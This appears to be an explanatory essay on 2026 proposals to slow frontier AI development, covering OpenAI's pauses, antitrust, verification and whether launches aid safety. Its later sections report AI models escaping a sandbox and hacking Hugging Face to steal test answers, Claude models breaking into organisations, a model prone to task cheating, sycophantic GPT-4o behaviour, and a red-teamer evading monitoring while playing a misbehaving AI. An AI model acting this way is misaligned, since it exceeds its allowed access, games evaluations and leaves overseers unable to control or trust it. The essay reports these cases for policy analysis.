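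### From a petition to a proposed speed limit

Agreement on slowing down began with employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement signed by 1,171 people, asked the US government to help develop the means for a slowdown. Senior figures also signed, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. With common knowledge, each company knows that the others share its worry, which matters if a company will hold back only when it expects its rivals to do the same. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

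Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked at a staff meeting in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The next day, 12 September, Amodei published his essay. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

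Amodei wants companies to take long enough to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have, but he doesn't ask anyone to halt training. He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

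Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This was the day's second promise on transparency. On speed, all four only endorsed a principle, but that was still a change from March 2023, when Musk was the only one of them who had backed a pause.

Seventeen days later, President Trump brought the companies to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four levels of checks, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by each company's board, and refers vaguely to future laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes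 that it is voluntary. It also sets no limit on speed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord spread the idea of outside evaluators to companies that hadn't volunteered for them. But the government did not want to slow anyone down. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) describes the vice president promoting the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

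Pachocki made the first numerical proposal in an essay on 22 November, which Stanciuc (2026) covers in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. His measure is perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from testing models on internal code that was not in their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

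If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 as the models went from unreliable chatbots to systems capable of research mathematics. A limit would therefore need very precise measurement, since a discrepancy of 0.02 in log perplexity between two labs' tests would be nearly a tenth of the total drop. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, pointed out that the two companies' numbers can't be compared directly because each lab tests on its own private code.

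Kaplan's other main objection is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be the more dangerous route.

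Altman and Brockman took up the idea of successive limits on 30 November. The education researcher Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's essay, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The essay doesn't specify where any limit would be, so the criticism is fair to the text. It is less fair to the exchange that followed, since two competitors had published figures they previously guarded and had begun to argue about which measurement would work. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki was still urging the labs to agree on "a stopping point".

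### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 come closest to a test of how one company's restraint affects the others. The first resulted from the evaluation of Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development.

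On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's internal research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. Axios described the slowdown as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

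OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the pause was the company's second in three months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause on 28 September, argues for a stricter rule under which developers, including OpenAI, would have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

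OpenAI kept selling products during both pauses. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and demand was so heavy that it temporarily closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers. On 29 September, while its best models were still idle, it presented a new personal assistant and other products at its annual developer conference. Customers would hardly have noticed that OpenAI had paused, so anyone checking a promise to slow down would have to look inside the company.

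Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but they gave no figure. Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, and the first covered only part of the training. Astra's popularity had also left OpenAI short of computing power, so it may have had other uses for the chips that weren't training models. If so, the pauses hurt OpenAI less than they would have in a month with lower demand.

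No other developer is publicly known to have stopped training to match OpenAI's pause. Anthropic had suspended its cybersecurity tests in July, but that was because of its own breaches. The charts it published in December include internal models from August and September, so its development seems to have continued during both pauses. It sold Claude Fable 5 throughout and released Fable 5.2 in November. It is not known whether any developer rushed out a product to take advantage of OpenAI's pause.

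Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said it was a precaution, not a response to an incident, and Lotz doesn't link it to OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI's two earlier pauses may have made the delay easier, but that is a guess.

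Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to improve later models. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. The wait Anthropic adopted alone is thus 16 to 23 per cent as long as the one it would accept if everyone had to wait. Part of the gap may reflect caution about an untried rule, but the rest seems to show roughly how much competition limits a company that says it wants to slow down.

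Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic would expect these numbers to shift if there were coordination on pacing. If several labs published such measurements regularly, someone could check whether rivals slow down when one lab holds back, as they do in Gan's model. No such series existed when OpenAI paused.

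### Antitrust, verification and other obstacles

A shared limit on the pace of AI development could break US antitrust law, since competitors may not agree to restrict output. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right because they were discussing different measures. Hiring evaluators, reporting incidents and sharing test methods don't restrict output, but an agreed cap on capability might. Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would adopt the limits individually. This could reduce the legal risk, but courts can infer an agreement from companies' behavior.

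The US government already has ways to reduce the antitrust risk of cooperation. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although its answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out a voluntary agreement the government has approved. A formal exemption from Congress would offer more certainty. All of these depend on the government wanting a slowdown, and Trump vowed on the day of the accord not to "stifle" AI.

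Verification is hard even when a company is willing, because the evidence that would best show whether it is pacing itself would often help competitors go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but rivals had to trust its judgment of the evidence they could not see.

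Evaluators who work inside several companies could partly solve this by checking the evidence privately and publishing only whether each company had kept its promise. Rivals would need to trust the evaluators, and the evaluators would need enough independence to report a violation. METR's findings also show why someone should check. It estimated that models from Anthropic, the company calling most loudly for slower frontier development, were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and October 2025.

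Personal hostility has hindered public statements less than one might expect. Musk had lost a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI earlier in 2026, yet he and Altman endorsed the same essay within hours of each other. But endorsing an essay requires no trust, unlike secretly exchanging training plans or accepting a limit that the other side could quietly exceed. Basu also describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, and the Defense Department had cut off his company that spring. This is a further difficulty because any legal protection for coordination would have to come from the same administration.

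Financial pressure also works against cooperation. Martin pointed out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks had fallen after the September calls for a slowdown. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, saying the company could make safety decisions more easily while private. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also expect returns.

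Anthropic listed in November. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. This is some evidence that investors don't always punish restraint, but one morning's trading can't show that they reward it.

Even if American companies all agreed to slow down, their lead over Chinese developers would limit how far they could. Amodei writes that if they slow by more than that lead, the Chinese developers will pull ahead. For example, if the lead is six months and American companies work at half speed, they lose half a month of it every month, and it is gone after a year. The slowdown would have given them six more months to reach the same point than they would have had at full speed.

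Amodei also argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. China's best open models trail the American frontier by months, so a voluntary American slowdown alone probably couldn't provide that much time. The lead would have to grow, or China would have to slow down too. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips to widen the lead. To get China to slow down, he suggests starting with narrow bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, before attempting joint testing or a speed limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes an incident hotline that the White House had agreed on with China. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that Chinese developers were having second thoughts of their own.

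### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics with very different politics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep them ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage) or an election-season stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is far friendlier to regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.

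How much a limit would protect the leader depends on its design. A fixed ceiling on capability stops the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up, while a limit on the rate of progress keeps the companies in their existing order. Pachocki's proposal is closer to a fixed ceiling and Amodei's compulsory wait is closer to a rate limit, so the accusation fits Amodei's plan better. Evaluators and audits would also be harder for a small company to afford than for a large one, although a newcomer wouldn't face the frontier rules until it got near the frontier.

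The companies have partly met Sacks's challenge. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, and Anthropic delayed a model and opened itself to evaluators, all without a law requiring it. The proposals also continued after the midterm elections on 3 November, which counts against the idea that they were a campaign tactic. But delays of 25 days and six weeks are small sacrifices for companies of this size, and neither company has accepted a rule that would make it give up the lead.

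Amodei writes that his "race to the top" works best for whoever is leading, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is part of the case against Anthropic. As evidence that the strategy works, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

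Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic is drawing others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and that the second doesn't make up for the first if even the best current practices are inadequate. Amodei admits that a company in second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one. The disagreement is therefore about how much more influence a company has when it leads, which nobody has measured.

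### Why the turn came in 2026

The companies' explanations mostly concern events inside their laboratories. Amodei says he changed his mind because of how quickly AI had begun to improve AI since the summer and because of the Hugging Face breach. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. OpenAI's August statement cites the breach too, along with an unreleased model. None of this required a public launch, although OpenAI's executives had been hurrying the tests that led to the breach to meet release dates.

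Public alarm and politics explain the timing better. In the week before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, echoed him. With the midterms 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing to stay in session and act, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The breach happened in July, but the chief executives didn't unite behind a slowdown until September, when the threat of legislation was much stronger.

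Launches contributed to this indirectly. Martin says the warnings reached a wide public partly because more people use AI and can see for themselves how powerful it is. Martin also cites a report by Anthropic that users had tried to get Claude's help with research relevant to biological weapons, which was possible only because people outside the company could use the model. Siddiqui adds that rapid releases, including GPT-6 Astra, had fed unease among the public and inside the companies.

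It is unclear how much any of this mattered compared with the breach. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by 2025 without a comparable demand for restraint, so wide use alone wasn't enough to create one. The demand also came from the employees who signed the July statement, who had seen models that the public had not. They were mainly concerned about the automation of AI research, not products already on sale.

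## Could launches do more good than harm for collective safety?

Supporters of launching can infer from the employees' July statement that the public can't prepare for models that only insiders have seen. They also argue that launches expose faults through public use, prompt governments to act, avoid a sudden jump in capability and give careful companies influence over careless ones. Some launches bring these benefits, but a developer could get several of them from a restricted release or an outside evaluation, which would put less pressure on rivals.

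### Learning from use

OpenAI releases a series of gradually stronger models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, traces this approach to a change in the company's view of AGI. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap, and thought the best preparation was to treat even weak models with great caution. It now expects AGI to be one point in a steady series, in which case each model is practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test", because people who expected a leap thought it was bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

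Large numbers of users help developers find rare faults, which seldom appear in small tests. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. A restricted release to 10,000 people who hold 50 conversations each raises the chance to 99 per cent. A general launch with 100 million conversations would reveal the fault, but the model would also give the dangerous advice about a thousand times. For a fault like this one, developers would learn nearly as much from the first stage of a staged release as from a general launch. Only much rarer faults, or faults that depend on unusual users, need a bigger audience.

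OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good example of a developer learning from public use. The update made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The company then said publicly that its standard tests had missed the problem, although some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before release. Public use made the fault obvious, but OpenAI might have caught it earlier by giving those testers more weight.

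One objection is that a company mostly keeps what it learns from its users to itself, so rivals don't see its conversation logs or abuse reports. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, including the fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on another model's answers. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) accepted that AI companies need to protect their intellectual property but said this "must not be used as an excuse not to share information" about risks.

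Developers have a harder time hiding a product's failures after it launches. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users posted conversations in which it threatened them or declared its love. Every developer could see that long conversations made a chatbot erratic, and Microsoft soon limited chats to five turns. Rivals therefore learn from a launch, but mainly about faults that are embarrassing enough to spread. They learn of less visible findings, such as a new way to get a chatbot's help with a weapon, only if the company that launched the product shares them.

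Another objection is that a company can withdraw a hosted model but can't always undo the harm people have already done with it. OpenAI accepts this for stronger models. It says it may limit them to trusted users or controlled settings, or keep an AI private and release only the tools it has developed.

OpenAI now describes its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected a sudden leap to AGI. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees and argues that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, OpenAI's doctrine supports releasing models in small steps and learning from each one, but gives no reason to prefer a fast, wide launch.

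### Making governments pay attention

The next argument is that politicians and voters didn't take AI seriously until they could use it, and that companies had little reason to make joint commitments until governments were paying attention. Polls fit this account. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and 52 per cent were by August 2023. GPT-4, the erratic Bing chatbot and the open letter calling for a pause all came between the two surveys, so ChatGPT can't account for the whole increase.

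ChatGPT probably made the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI stricter and the subject more urgent, but the subject was already on the agenda. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. National governments had been drafting their own provisions for them before ChatGPT existed, and agreed on them six days after its launch. The European Parliament voted for specific rules in June 2023, and the final law contains them.

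In the United States the effect didn't last. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A year later, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were now driving many political decisions.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also counts against giving ChatGPT much credit for persuading policymakers. He recalls that for years most of them saw AI as another consumer app, and that it was hard to convince them to do anything but leave it alone. He says the evidence became undeniable only in 2026, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but not released to the public.

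The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 also drew political attention without a launch. Within days, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Other members proposed letting the government suspend dangerous models, or requiring developers to build in a way to shut them down. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that both parties were keeping AI near the top of the agenda, though a law had little chance of passing before the November election.

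An accident is a bad way to inform the public, though voters may have understood this one better because many of them already used AI. A company can instead show what a model can do before selling it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra while the model was still internal.

The main objection to the argument that launches raise awareness builds on Habryka's worry that ChatGPT would draw in money and new competitors, who could act faster than governments. Musk founded xAI within months, while the European rules for general-purpose models didn't begin to apply until August 2025. Defenders of the argument can use Christiano's reply that another good chatbot would soon have had the same effect. If so, governments would have noticed that chatbot too, and ChatGPT brought forward both the benefit and the harm by the same few months.

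### Avoiding a sudden jump

An overhang is unused potential that could produce a sudden jump in AI. A compute overhang builds up if chips become cheaper and more plentiful while nobody trains larger models, so whoever resumes can take a big step. A capability overhang builds up if a developer keeps improving its models in private, so the public sees years of progress arrive in a single product.

OpenAI used the idea of a compute overhang to defend moving quickly. Its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then develop slowly. An early start would mean "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". OpenAI also thought short timelines were "more amenable to coordination", perhaps because fewer competitors would have had time to enter the field.

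This argument supports training models but not selling them, because a company that trains a large model and keeps it private has still used the chips. In the same essay, OpenAI makes a separate argument about launches, saying that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

The usual reply is that launches pay for faster progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Higher revenue gives companies more money for computing power, which they use to build better models that bring in more revenue.

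Frequent launches could give the public smaller jumps in capability but speed up progress overall. Suppose capability rises by one unit a month. A developer that launches every three months releases three new units each time, while one that waits a year releases twelve. If revenue from the regular launches makes progress 30 per cent faster, each step is still under four units, but capability reaches twelve units after about nine months instead of a year. Security teams that learn by practising on each new model might prefer the smaller steps. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law would be better off with slower progress, unless it won't start work until it sees a product.

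Altman's other plans weakened his argument. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand global chip production. Critics pointed out that a vast new supply of chips would create the overhang he had warned about.

Gradual release also depends on enough time between launches. In a discussion quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued that human delays used to leave natural gaps between models, during which researchers could probe the latest one and companies could strengthen their defences. Those gaps have been shrinking. Hammond fitted a straight line to past release dates, which projected a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted such a schedule would make sense and suspected that new models would be "private by default" by then. He wanted developers to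 agree on artificial gaps. If he is right about the natural gaps, the time between launches protected society, and competition tends to reduce that time.

### What outsiders can see

Developers can stop launching products without stopping development. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, says that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI, in *Built for broad benefit*, expects AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Because this work needs no customers, developers could keep their best models for it. The public and rival developers would then know less about the frontier, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when rivals know less.

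In its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR warned that tests before a public launch come too late for some dangers. It asked developers to disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they don't release, and to publish their policies for deciding when to train larger models. It accepted that some details have to stay secret for security.

The Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased model that OpenAI called "even more capable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for a cybersecurity test and confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet access. The models broke out and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI was unaware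 of the attack as it happened and took several days to notice that the models had escaped, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July.

Rep. Casar's office then had to write to OpenAI asking it to name the models, because press reports left it unclear whether they were two models or two versions of one. After the news, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April, and Anthropic hadn't noticed it for about three months.

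Outsiders could not test the unreleased model involved in the breach, which supports the argument for launching. But they could use GPT-5.6 Sol. The Center for AI Safety notes that recent evaluations had suggested Sol was especially prone to cheating on tasks, so access to it provided a clue. Outsiders could not learn from that access that OpenAI would run Sol without guardrails in a sandbox that leaked. A launch lets people examine a product but not how the company uses its models internally, which is what the breach depended on.

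METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR, an outside evaluator, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded in May that these models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and the breach came two months later.

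One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors can read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't reading the researcher's notes. If they had been, they would have caught the plan almost at once. For this kind of risk, METR thinks regular reviews of a whole company are much more promising than reviews of one model at its launch.

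But evaluators see only what a company shows them. After the breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Platformer reports that three researchers worked on it for six days and that OpenAI did not have to let them in. In a September letter, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and cited research suggesting that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a comparison with a plane crash, after which the public would be furious if the manufacturer limited the investigation, and calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

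A thorough investigation would need much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's list includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

Evaluators' findings can also reach the public late. Anthropic had METR review a private version of a risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July.

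Testers of public models don't depend on the developer's permission. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on how well public models do AI research. It came out two weeks after Anthropic had redacted most of the strongest evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal progress. Access to public models and access to a developer's internal work therefore reveal different things.

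| | Public launch | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The model on sale | Anyone can test it | Can test it |
| Unreleased models | Not visible | Visible if the company agrees |
| Internal use and monitoring | Not visible | Visible if the company agrees |
| Who decides what to publish | The tester | Often partly the company |

A law giving evaluators a right of access would remove most of the advantage launches have here. Without such a law, a company that stopped launching could also decide how much anyone else knew about its models.

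### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic is the best-known company that justifies selling frontier AI on grounds of safety. The reasoning is that a company has to build the strongest models to study them, and that it needs customers because building them costs more than donors would give. Customers also give it standing with governments and rivals. In his policy essay, Amodei lists state transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois, and promises substantial money for new proposals on testing and job losses. This support for legislation is separate from the hoped-for "race to the top", since a law binds rivals whether or not they want to follow Anthropic's example.

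Amodei also writes that other companies have come to agree with positions that Anthropic had spent several years arguing for. Anthropic may have persuaded them, but the same essay says that the evidence of danger had become undeniable, and that alone could have changed their minds.

One objection is that every competitor can make this argument. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build it more carefully. At most one company can be the most careful, but any company that believes it is the one has a reason to keep up. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing each other towards superintelligence". On that view, founding a new safety-minded developer has mainly added another competitor.

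Defenders of launches can answer that companies spend their money differently and that outsiders can check how. The figures published so far are unflattering. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, quoted by Mowshowitz in August 2026, estimated that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers, or about 2 per cent, worked on aligning and controlling AI that can improve itself. The estimate leaves out other safety work and rests only on Shavit's personal knowledge, but it suggests that commercial success doesn't automatically fund much research on the most serious risks.

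Organizations can have some kinds of influence without selling a product. METR sells no frontier models, yet it has tested unreleased ones at four developers. METR's *Updates* (2026) records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That wouldn't pay to train a frontier model, and METR depends on companies that train them, so outside groups can't do every kind of safety research. But they can do much of the checking without adding to the competition.

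### Danger, rivals and the value of waiting

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Developers could count the serious faults they find in internal tests, in restricted releases and after a general launch, which would show how much the general launch adds. It would be harder to measure how much launch revenue speeds up research, or how much a careful company changes its rivals' conduct, because both require guessing what would have happened otherwise.

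People can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about a launch. Suppose its benefits are worth 1 and it adds a one-in-5,000 chance of an irreversible disaster. Someone who puts the harm of that disaster at 1,000 gets an expected loss of 0.2 and goes ahead. Someone who puts it at 10,000 gets an expected loss of 2 and refuses. They may differ over how much future generations matter, or over whether a company may take such a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and more testing won't settle either question.

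The strength of the case also depends on who else could supply the same capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ (lambda) a year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*)

Commey's starting values for the yearly rate of finding a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who might steal a model or use a foreign one, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year of withholding, 39 per cent of those attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of defenders, so withholding would delay defenders more. But it would also stop casual attackers, who have almost no other source, and released weights can't be recalled. Commey finds that either consideration can make withholding the better choice, and that the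 results depend heavily on the assumed values.

If everyone could get a comparable model within about three months, λ in the same formula would be 4, and fewer than 2 per cent would still be without one after a year. In that case, one company's restraint would achieve little. If rivals were about five years behind, 82 per cent would still be without one after a year, so holding back would protect people for much longer.

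Withholding a model achieves least when rivals are close, but that is also when a launch is most likely to make them cut corners and may do most to speed up the race. What developers learn from users may justify that risk if the model's faults are easy to fix. For a dangerous model, a restricted release or an agreement with rivals would be safer than either a general launch or withholding alone. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the downsides of launching, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits.

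The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is already great enough that a single lab should stop capabilities research on its own, partly because that would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz didn't agree in August 2026, but was much less confident than two weeks earlier. Their disagreement is about developing models rather than releasing them, and keeping the model off the market didn't prevent the Hugging Face breach.
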